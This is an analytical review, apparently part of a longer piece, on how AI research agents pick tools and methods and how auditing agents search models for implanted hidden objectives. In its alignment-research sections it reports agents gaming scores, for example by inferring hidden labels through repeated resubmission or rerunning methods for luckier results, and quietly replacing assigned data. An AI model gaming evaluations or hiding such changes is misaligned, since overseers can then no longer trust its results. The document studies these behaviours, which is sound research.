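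Those eight models are now old, but newer papers describe similar habits. According to *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), code models fall back on Python when the prompt leaves the language open, and often use Python idioms even in a Rust project. A test in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) let models use whichever Python library seemed best. Every model chose the same library for web requests every time, and another for checking data. Both are sensible choices, so their agreement doesn't prove the models chose badly.

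Agents also tend to choose old versions of popular libraries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that ten models mostly picked versions released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended, and that these choices caused 17 to 55% of installation failures. Researchers can see when an installation fails, but outdated code can also cause errors that are harder to notice. In interpretability, an agent that writes code in an outdated style could reintroduce the silent bug that Dumas described, where an update changed what a model's layers returned.

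Unlike Twist's models, newer agents often write their own code instead of choosing a product. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real code repositories. Custom code was the most common answer and appeared in 12 of 20 categories. In a later survey, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code made up 21.4% of Claude Fable's choices, up from 11% two model generations earlier. But whenever Fable wrote its own cache, it left a note naming the popular product Redis as the replacement. It also chose GitHub Actions for automated builds and Stripe for payments every time, up from 93.8% and 91.4% for the earlier models in Amplifying's *Tech Directory*.

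### Do popular tools deserve the preference?

It makes sense for agents to prefer popular tools if they do better work with them. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had five models try 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages, and submitted the first answer to each to an automatic judge. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of the puzzles in Python, but 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket.

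Gu and colleagues found a similar gap when agents built whole applications. The researchers specified the frameworks and then only passed error messages back to the agent. Agents typically needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream frameworks, but often five to ten with niche ones. The researchers call this a Matthew effect, after the biblical idea that the rich get richer. Popular tools have more training data, so agents use them better, which attracts more users. Those users then write more code for the next models to learn from.

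Because the prompts specified the language or framework, these tests measured how well agents use a tool, not which tool they prefer. Popular frameworks are also more mature, and Gu and colleagues do not establish how much of the gap existed before AI. They tested agents from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Their detailed results also suggest that reliability doesn't fully explain the preference for Python. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well in C++ (78.8%) as in Python, and reached 71.2% in Rust. GPT-4o-mini, which both research teams tested, solved 42.0% of the puzzles in Python, 41.7% in C++ and 45.5% in Java. Avoiding Racket makes sense, but these scores give little reason to avoid C++ for a trading platform, though short puzzles are an imperfect guide to large projects.

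### When existing code conflicts with an agent's habits

Research agents often start with code someone else wrote. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran 5,625 trials to find out what agents do when that code conflicts with their own preferences or new instructions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

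In the main experiment, each agent had to add a function to a small web application for managing projects and tasks. The function had to look up one task and return its details. Zhu and colleagues examined six choices, each with two answers that their hidden tests accepted.

| Choice | Agents' default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of a task's ID | Number | Text |
| Name of a field | project_id | projectId |
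| Name of a yes-or-no field | completed | is_completed |
| Form of the reply | Details alone | Details inside a "data" field |
| Response to a missing task | Return an error directly | Pass the error to a central handler |
| Finding a priority's label | Look it up in a table | Go through a chain of if–else tests |

To find the agents' defaults, the researchers removed every existing function that could serve as an example. Agents from both companies made the same choice in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then restored six files, three for handling tasks and three for projects, all written in the opposite style. The agents followed the existing code instead of their defaults in 359 of 360 trials.

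In other trials, the files used conflicting styles. The new function concerned tasks, so the task files were the closer precedent. Agents adopted a style in 96% of trials when all three task files used it and the project files did not, but in 4% when only the three project files used it. In all 45 trials in which Sonnet faced project files with a conflicting ID format, those files were in its context, and it discussed the conflict in 22 transcripts, so the agents hadn't simply overlooked the project files.

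In the trials on priority labels, when the task files used if–else tests and the more distant project files used a lookup table, the agents chose the table in only 7 of 60 trials, even though it was also their default.

Small changes in where examples appeared sometimes mattered as much as the number of examples. GPT-6 Sol went from never using text IDs to using them in all 15 trials when the researchers moved two examples to different task files. Sonnet copied a single example of projectId in 11 of 15 trials when the example was in the file that lists tasks, but ignored two examples in the other task files. Zhu and colleagues don't know why that file had so much influence.

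Written instructions could override the existing code. When all six existing files used the opposite style, agents produced working code in the requested style in 59 of 60 trials if a rule named that style and said it took precedence. They did so in 38 of 60 trials with a code example but no rule, and in none without guidance. Sonnet ignored the example in all 15 trials on ID format, although it had readily copied the ID format of an existing file.

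In the trials that varied the existing files, the task description told agents to follow the code's conventions, which could explain much of the effect. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran trials on four open-source projects in three programming languages, without guidance on the choice. The agents followed the nearby code in all 945 successful trials on error handling that the researchers could classify, and in 85% of the 417 trials on the form of the reply. A written rule again worked, with agents following it in 117 of 120 trials.

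### What this predicts for a research codebase

Suppose a laboratory gives an agent a folder of interpretability experiments in which every script loads Gemma 2 through TransformerLens and trains a linear probe. These results predict that the agent's next script will do much the same, even if the agent would have written something different in an empty folder. Sparse autoencoder experiments elsewhere in the repository would make little difference. The person who wrote the first few scripts could therefore influence hundreds of later experiments, including through details that nobody chose deliberately.

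If a laboratory has already built its experiments on an obscure library, an agent will probably keep using it instead of switching to a popular one. Agents' changes to real software seem similarly conservative. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the new libraries agents add are mostly for testing and development, so the finished program seldom depends on them.

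But Zhu and colleagues studied minor style choices, and their results may not apply to the choice of a research method. Code in either style passed the tests, so an agent lost nothing by copying the existing style, and matching a project's conventions is good programming practice. The choice between a probe and an autoencoder, however, affects what an experiment costs and what it can find, and an agent might well switch after a failed run. No agent in the trials had to decide what to investigate.

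Models don't always keep the tools that existing code uses, either. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models replaced cloud services in existing code without being asked. The prediction is therefore fairly likely to hold for data formats and library calls, but much less likely to hold for methods. If it does hold for methods, a written rule would be an easy remedy.

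### Choosing methods, datasets and questions

AI agents doing research have not always followed written rules. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper with very little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work, and Claude Code, running 2025 models, wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed. The fourth, on detecting jailbreaks, produced a paper for a conference that required AI first authors.

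Claude Code repeatedly fell back on familiar tools. Despite instructions to search for the latest version of a library for the card game Hanabi, it installed an older version it treated as standard, without searching. It also ignored the format of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and tried to load ordinary "Prompt" and "Response" columns. When an experiment crashed, it often attributed the crash to the library and went back to a version from its training data.

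In another attempt, the plan combined two complicated methods for learning and planning. Claude Code reached its time limits after 1% of the training and switched to a simpler, standard form of reinforcement learning, so the original idea never got a fair test. If the agent had reported only that the project failed, a reader might have blamed the idea, which is the error that Hooker's stronger claim describes.

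Trehan and Chopra ran no controlled comparisons, so they can't say how common these failures are or prove that training data caused them. Their agents ignored instructions that Zhu's agents would probably have followed. Zhu's models are newer and may be better at following instructions, but Zhu and colleagues also set much shorter tasks, and following the rule didn't lead to errors in them.

A controlled experiment on benchmarks gives firmer evidence of a shortcut. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a puzzle in which a system must work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They made 20 datasets of varying difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the list for every run and asked two automated research systems to choose four. The datasets were new, so neither system could prefer one because it was popular.

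One system, Agent Laboratory, chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would produce that set about once in 4,845 attempts. The other, The AI Scientist v2, chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers added the best existing score for each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%, although only about a third of its research plans named any benchmark. If newer agents also favor the top of a list, the order of the ready-made evaluations in Inspect's documentation could affect which ones they use.

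Both systems also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or with data they generated themselves, and didn't always disclose this in the paper. In one case, the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose its own research question. In five runs, GPT-6.1 Sol had a laptop, public data and 12 hours to produce a draft. Its instructions were to start from recent technologies, with a focus on societal problems. No run had access to the others, yet four of the five papers used satellite embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images), and two used the same national inventory of wetlands.

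The agent dropped some questions because it could not get the tools they required. In one run, its second-highest-scoring idea was to test whether a sound-separation model preserves faint bird calls. It gave this up because it had no access to the model's weights or outputs, much as the academics Bucknall and Trager interviewed abandoned projects on closed models.

Fujimura attributes part of the convergence to the instructions, which required technology with public outputs and some public way to check the answers. Few resources met both conditions. During development, the wording of the instructions seemed to affect the general subject more than the tools did. In one run, seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing time. In the next run, the instructions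 dropped the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems, and 14 of the 15 questions were about such problems. Other instructions also changed between these runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those two changes.

The papers agents read can also narrow their ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas that agents had developed from sets of five papers. The average distance in meaning from the five papers was 0.322 for the agents' ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same five papers. The agents wrote proposals without running any experiments, so a missing library or a small GPU can't have stopped them from carrying out a more distant idea.

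### Training data, nearby files or reliability?

An agent might choose TransformerLens because its training data contained many examples of it, because the scripts in its folder already use it, or because it works better than the alternatives. The agent would be judging the tool on its merits only in the third case. The same three explanations are possible for the methods that agents favoured in Anthropic's alignment experiments.

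*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of training data by changing it. The study gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, five interchangeable tools for identifying the language of a text, then trained it further on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with one tool's description. The model chose that tool in 0.6% of cases before the extra training and 12.8% afterwards. Exposure can therefore make a model choose a tool more often, but it was far from decisive here, since an even split would have given the tool 20%. Across the seven models in the wider study, the best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the user's request. Models with no strong favourite tended to pick tools near the top of the list.

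The shared defaults that Zhu and colleagues found are weaker evidence about training data, because the default was also the most direct way to write the code. They did isolate the effect of nearby files by changing the files while keeping the task the same. Luo and colleagues similarly isolated the effect of a list's order, and their invented datasets rule out earlier exposure.

None of these studies isolated the effect of reliability. Gu and colleagues measured it, but the popular tools they tested were both more mature and more common in training data. A clean test would compare two tools that are equally familiar to the agent but differ in reliability. Even then, familiarity creates some of the reliability, since an agent makes fewer mistakes with code it has seen often. For an agent with 12 hours to finish a paper, the popular tool is usually the sensible choice, whether it works better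 because it is familiar or because it is mature. The distinction matters more to the field, because an agent's early failures with an unfamiliar tool may reflect its lack of practice and reveal little about the method the tool was built for.

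## What did automated alignment researchers do with the tools they were given?

People who run automated alignment experiments choose the models, tests and computing budget before the agents start work, and those choices affect what the agents find. Wen and colleagues explain most of their choices in their study of weak-to-strong supervision. They also describe development runs with other setups, so readers can see some of the effects of these choices.

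### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model plays the part of the people. It labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn the task without ever seeing the correct labels. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

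PGR = (larger model's score − small model's score) / (larger model's score with correct labels − small model's score)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the larger one would score 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the larger model to 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

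The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test questions. But their best method also worked on separate maths and coding datasets, so its success wasn't limited to the original test. Another of their methods worked on maths but failed on coding.

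### How the equipment affected the results

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues wanted speed, a large gap between the two models, and a teacher that did better than guessing. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or in-context learning (putting examples in the prompt) mostly failed on models this small, and nobody reran the failed ones on a more capable model.

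The choice of open-weight models, by contrast, let the agents try ideas they couldn't have tried if they could only send prompts to a company's model. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used no labels and searched the student's internal activity for a direction that separates true from false. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's own internal representation of the text.

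Wen and colleagues had also built maths and coding tasks for the agents, but the agents kept finding ways to avoid the supervision problem. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and in coding they ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers therefore used these tasks only to check finished methods. The agents spent their 800 hours on people's preferences between chatbot answers because that dataset was the hardest to cheat on. This is a sensible reason, but it has little to do with the dataset's importance for alignment.

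Agents also found a shortcut in the scoring program. For the examples they were least sure about, they changed one prediction at a time, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks.

A less obvious influence was how agents looked up one another's results. In development runs, the researchers tried a database with keyword search, then a more flexible search service, and finally a copy of all the findings in each agent's own workspace, with which the agents did best. Even with the flexible service, agents typed keyword-like queries, so they found only what they already knew to look for. With local files, they could browse and come across useful results by accident. The researchers did not confirm this at full scale, but the development runs suggest that a minor software decision can determine which earlier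 findings agents build on.

The agents also received helper code and working versions of the earlier methods. When all nine started without an assigned direction, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Claude's training data is a more likely cause of this narrowing than the supplied code. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list was also heavily skewed towards self-training. Nobody had tried the ideas on it yet, so failed experiments can't have caused the skew.

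The vague starting directions kept the ideas varied and led to faster progress and a higher final PGR. So a short instruction was enough to counteract much of the pull towards self-training, at least in this one comparison.

The researchers took a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the experiment and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training software and a different set of preference data. Scores rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method corrects doubtful labels by checking how strongly the untrained model prefers one answer to the other, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they had the model choose between A and B in a single token without reasoning first. If so, the method failed partly because the researchers lacked a better way to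 measure preferences, and the result is only weak evidence against it.

### Ten faults that already had tests

Chen and colleagues first published their study on the web as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which describes the ten faults better. They chose faults that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly have. Each fault also needed three to five sets of test items for the agents to improve on, and another set to hold back for a final check.

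Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. The labels had to be correct, the responses had to show the fault rather than a misunderstanding of the test, and the benchmark had to differ from the others for that fault. It also had to finish within about 30 minutes. If it took longer, they used a representative sample or replaced a slow grading model with a faster service that gave matching grades.

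They then looked for a small open-weight model with room for improvement. Before training, the model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for the fault, and each score had to cover at least 25 separately graded items. A score near zero might mean the model lacked an ability, and a score above 0.9 left too little to gain.

These rules are reasonable, but together they exclude some kinds of problem. A fault that appears in one test item out of 1,000 gives a starting score of 0.999, so rare faults could qualify only if a benchmark provoked them far more often than ordinary use does. Faults that take hours to appear would have needed a much shorter test. The agents never had to decide whether such problems mattered more than the ten on the list.

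Cost also determined how Chen and colleagues scored their larger experiments, in which agents worked on ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations for every trained model, so they used Petri, the auditing tool in which one AI model questions another, and scored all ten faults from the same conversations. The easiest way for a model to do well in these audits was to refuse more requests. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. In the run on the smaller model, this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

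In the main experiments, which tested one fault at a time, the agents improved the target model on all ten faults. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best of those ideas after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, so the result is better evidence of the value of repeated attempts than of who had the better first idea.

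### How similar were the methods?

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of those for sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. One technique also dominated the proposals for each of the other faults, though it was not always the same one.

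Every method had the same GPU and the same half-hour of training, so these limits can't explain by themselves why agents preferred self-distillation for one fault and preference optimisation for another. But the datasets, tests and target models differed from fault to fault, and could account for some of the change in preference.

The shared limits better explain what was missing everywhere. Of all the methods, 56% used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and 28% used preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning was rare, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes. In the weak-to-strong project, reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too small. Anyone judging by these two projects might conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor way to make models safer, although neither project tested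 it fairly. This is how Hooker's stronger claim would look in automated research, except that both teams are open about the limitation.

On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents started with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better. So they weren't simply repeating the first method they had read about. But both methods fit easily into half an hour on one GPU, so the switch doesn't show that agents would find a better method that needs more time or hardware.

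Agents also tried to exploit noise in the scores. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier result, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the most common form of cheating, but only one such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether more varied starting points would keep the methods varied. Working on jailbreaks, some teams of five agents received no human idea, some shared one, and some received five different ones. There were seven runs of each kind. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy of each group of 11 neighbouring methods:

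H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of methods in family *i*. The result is 0 if all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common.

Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy across method families, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all the teams were near 0.4 bits. For comparison, ten methods from one family and one from another would give 0.44. The extra ideas did not raise the scores either.

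This looks inconsistent with the weak-to-strong project, where different starting directions kept the agents working on different ideas. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas and told them to abandon an idea if another clearly did better after a fair try. The tasks also differed, and nobody has tested both kinds of guidance on the same task.

### Literature, tools or merit?

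The agents' favourite method for sycophancy builds on a well-known 2023 paper, which fits the view of Chen and colleagues that the dominant literature caused the convergence. But the survey the agents read included recipes for reproducing published methods, which also made those methods easier to implement. The agents could also copy one another's code from the shared forum, so the methods already at the top of the leaderboard were the easiest to extend. A method might therefore have spread because it was famous, because a recipe or code for it was available, or because it worked.

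The researchers ran experiments that bear on the last possibility. For sycophancy, they repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could do and compared the best method from each run.

| What the agents could use | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public datasets | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
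| The same, plus a term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The added term is a form of self-distillation, and 84% of the acceptable methods in that run used it. The unrestricted winner also used self-distillation, but first altered the frozen copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. The agents' preference for self-distillation against sycophancy was therefore apparently at least partly justified. The restricted run with the most freedom over data proposed more methods than any other but finished last, so extra attempts did not make up for the missing technique.

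Each row comes from a single run on one small model, though, so the difference between the first two rows may be chance. The table also has no results for power seeking, where nobody tried removing preference optimisation.

In the study's most realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. To keep the work cheap and fast, Chen and colleagues let it create training data but not propose new training methods. That restriction looks odd, because on sycophancy the training method had mattered much more than the data. The agent still did well. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used some 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Data may matter more in a stronger model that has already had some alignment training, or the agent might have done even better with more freedom,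 but the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A different set of runs, again on sycophancy, removed parts of the agents' working environment. The best method achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with everything in place and 17.1% without the shared forum. Without internet access, it achieved 29.4% if the agents had the literature survey and 20.7% if they didn't. The researchers say that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than these gaps, so the lower score without the survey is only weak evidence that the literature matters. The six-point rise when only the internet was removed is also more likely to be noise than a benefit of removing it.

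Even with many more runs, this experiment would not have settled why the agents converged, because it compared scores rather than the methods agents chose with and without the survey. Agents without the survey would also still have what the model learned about the same papers in training.

The most informative test forced the agents to be original. For sycophancy and power seeking, another model searched the web and rejected any proposal it rated 60 or lower out of 100 for surprise. The GPU, training time and benchmarks stayed the same. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The new winner scored higher than the old one on the sycophancy benchmarks and about the same on the power-seeking benchmarks.

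The tools did not force the agents to use their usual methods, because less obvious ones ran on the same equipment and scored at least as well. Merit alone does not easily explain the agents' choices either. On power-seeking, the more original method was far safer than the usual one in Petri audits that nobody had optimised for. The two had similar benchmark scores, so the agents' scores gave them no reason to look for the safer method. On sycophancy, the more original method did worse than the usual one in the audits and barely improved on the untrained model, so more original methods are not reliably safer.

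High scores didn't always mean better methods in the ordinary runs either. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard. On a scale where lower is safer, the winner scored 5.7 and a method near the middle scored 5.4, a difference well within the error. For deception, the work that moved agents from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may not have improved safety by any amount the audit could detect.

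Some evidence suggests that the convergence isn't peculiar to Claude. The best human idea for deception used the same basic mechanism as the best agent method: both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human researchers knew the same literature and worked under the same rules, including the half-hour limit and the ban on copying from stronger models. The literature, the tools or the idea's merit could explain their agreement with the agents equally well.

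On this evidence, the computing limit probably kept the agents from using reinforcement learning, and self-distillation was popular for reducing sycophancy partly because it worked. The literature's share of the remaining convergence is unknown, because Chen and colleagues compared the runs without the survey or the forum only by their scores, not by the methods the agents chose.

### The tools that won the first auditing game

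An auditing agent investigates a model for hidden problems, and researchers can measure a tool's effect by giving it to only some copies of the agent. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that the company later used to test such agents. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three succeeded.

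Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent with a chat interface, interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. The agent won 13% of the time when it worked alone. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one investigation, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed by chatting with the model.

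Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning the game. This finding comes from one model, and the researchers developed and tested their agent on the same game. The data search also depends on access that few outsiders have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to one country and a habit of inventing citations. Some models learned a behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, the tougher of which explicitly penalised confessions.

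The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The design called for 16 attempts for each model and set-up, or 11,648 investigations in total.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of a reply. Text completion makes the target continue raw text outside any conversation. The agent could use these tools directly or through a wrapper, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

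| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a wrapper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a wrapper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a wrapper | 58.0% |
| Results of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

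White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. On these models, the five white-box set-ups raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points after the tougher training. Sparse autoencoders occasionally helped a great deal. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from one to eight out of 16, but two of the wrapped tools achieved 15.

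### Why good tools didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Several tools that did well in this test did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes hardly used the tool it was given, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in an earlier summary that agents often used an effective tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. When agents used prefilling, they tended to write openings that the target would probably have produced anyway. Making a tool available is therefore not enough to get agents to put effort into using it, which counts against a simple version of the channelling argument.

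At other times the tool led agents to investigate the wrong things. Petri's ready-made scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the implanted behaviours resembled. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. The summaries helped agents detect a model that gives in to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But agents with summaries found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, while agents with only chat found it in 60. The agent and the targets were the same in both cases, so this is unusually direct evidence that a tool can change which hypotheses an agent investigates.

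The agents didn't always reach the right conclusion, even when they had good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents only asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The wrapper results are among the best evidence in automated research for Hooker's claim that unsuitable tools can make a good idea look like a failure. The agent did no better with the direct version of text completion than with chat alone. The wrapped version used the same underlying technique and came first. A laboratory that tested only the direct version could reasonably have concluded that the technique was useless and dropped it.

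However, the wrapped version could also run 100 prompts in one call, and tool output did not count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing many more of the target's responses rather than from better prompts. If so, the direct version saw too few responses, and it would still have been a mistake to reject the technique.

### What explains the reversal?

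Interpretability tools helped win the 2025 game, while black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*. The results conflict less than they seem to. None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* included a search of the training data, which was one of the two most important tools in 2025. White-box tools also still helped on models given document-based training, which was modelled on the 2025 game. They worked less well on other models, and black-box tools with a good wrapper did better on both kinds while using fewer resources.

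A tool's success rate therefore depends on the target, the agent and the software around the tool. A laboratory that chose tools for its agents based on the 2025 result would have invested in interpretability, while one that relied on *AuditBench* would have invested in programs that generate prompts. Either way, its agents would then have produced more findings with the favoured tool, and the other would have looked worse because it was used less. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will resemble.

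Interpretability tools may also have done poorly because the investigator was small, since a more capable agent might make better use of complicated output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names, and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. The agent had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some copies of the agent saw only the transcript, while others could also make five queries with a tool that reads the target's internal activity.

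The researchers had chosen three such tools, including a sparse autoencoder, because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions. This held for two target models and predictors from three model families, and after several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools' output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but it hardly ever indicated that the prompt had caused the behaviour.

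This test may be unfair to the tools, because most of the behaviour was simple and anyone able to run the model could check the answer directly. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for questions that cannot be checked this way, and Anthropic often uses them in its published assessments of new models. But most of the case studies in those assessments do not compare the tool's findings with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tools added.

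## Does cheap AI labour weaken the hold of existing tools?

In the experiments with automated alignment researchers, people supplied the models, tests and scoring programs. But the agents could all write software, so an agent might build the tool it needs if none exists. Existing tools would then have much less influence on what gets studied, though the size of the drop depends on how much of a new tool's cost is labour that agents can do.

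### A model of the choice

A team with a budget *M* can pursue one of two ideas. Idea A can use existing tools, while idea B needs a new tool that costs *F* to build. Each experiment costs *c* and produces research worth *v*. If the team picks A, it can run *M*/*c*A experiments. If it picks B, it has only *M* − *F* left to spend on experiments. B is therefore the better choice when

(1 − *F*/*M*) × (*v*B/*c*B) > *v*A/*c*A

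Suppose *M* is 100, experiments on both ideas cost the same, and each experiment on B is worth twice as much as one on A. Then B is the better choice only if its tool costs less than 50.

| Who builds the tool | *F* | Value of choosing B, if A is worth 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 80 | 0.40 | A |
| Agents do all the work at a tenth of the cost | 8 | 1.84 | B |
| Agents do 20 of the 80 at a tenth of the cost; the other 60 is human validation or access to models | 62 | 0.76 | A |

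In the first case the team is right to drop an idea that is twice as good. In the third case A would still be the better choice even if the agents' labour were free, because *F* would still be 60. For B to be the better choice, each experiment on it would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much as one on A. So once labour is cheap, the choice depends almost entirely on the part of the cost that agents can't reduce.

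Cheap labour can also change the other quantities. If agents cut the cost of experiments on both ideas by the same proportion, the comparison stays the same. A bigger budget helps B, since a team with 200 to spend should build the tool even if it costs 80. Cheaper tools also reduce the loss from a wrong guess. Nobody knows what B is worth before testing it, and a team with 100 to spend that builds the tool and then abandons B has at most 20 left for A if the tool cost 80, but up to 92 if it cost 8.

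### Agents judged on short runs

The model assumes that whoever chooses cares about the whole budget, but an agent may care only about its current run. If the budget of 100 is split into ten runs of 10 and the tool costs 8, an agent that picks B in the first run has enough left for two experiments. These are worth 4 in total if an experiment on A is worth 1, while an agent that picks A gets 10. If the tool carries over to later runs, B is ahead by the end of the second run and reaches 184 after ten, against 100 for A. But an agent judged on each run separately will pick A every time, unless the tool costs less than 5.

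The agents in Chen and colleagues' study were partly in this position. They kept a memory file and shared a forum, so they could have reused a tool, but building one earned no credit on the leaderboard.

Companies can face a similar problem. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, modelled firms that compete on price and fall behind while they learn a new technology. Such firms may fail to adopt a better technology, or may prefer one that pays off sooner but is worth less overall, because a rival can win the customers they need to learn. The result therefore applies better to competing laboratories than to a single agent.

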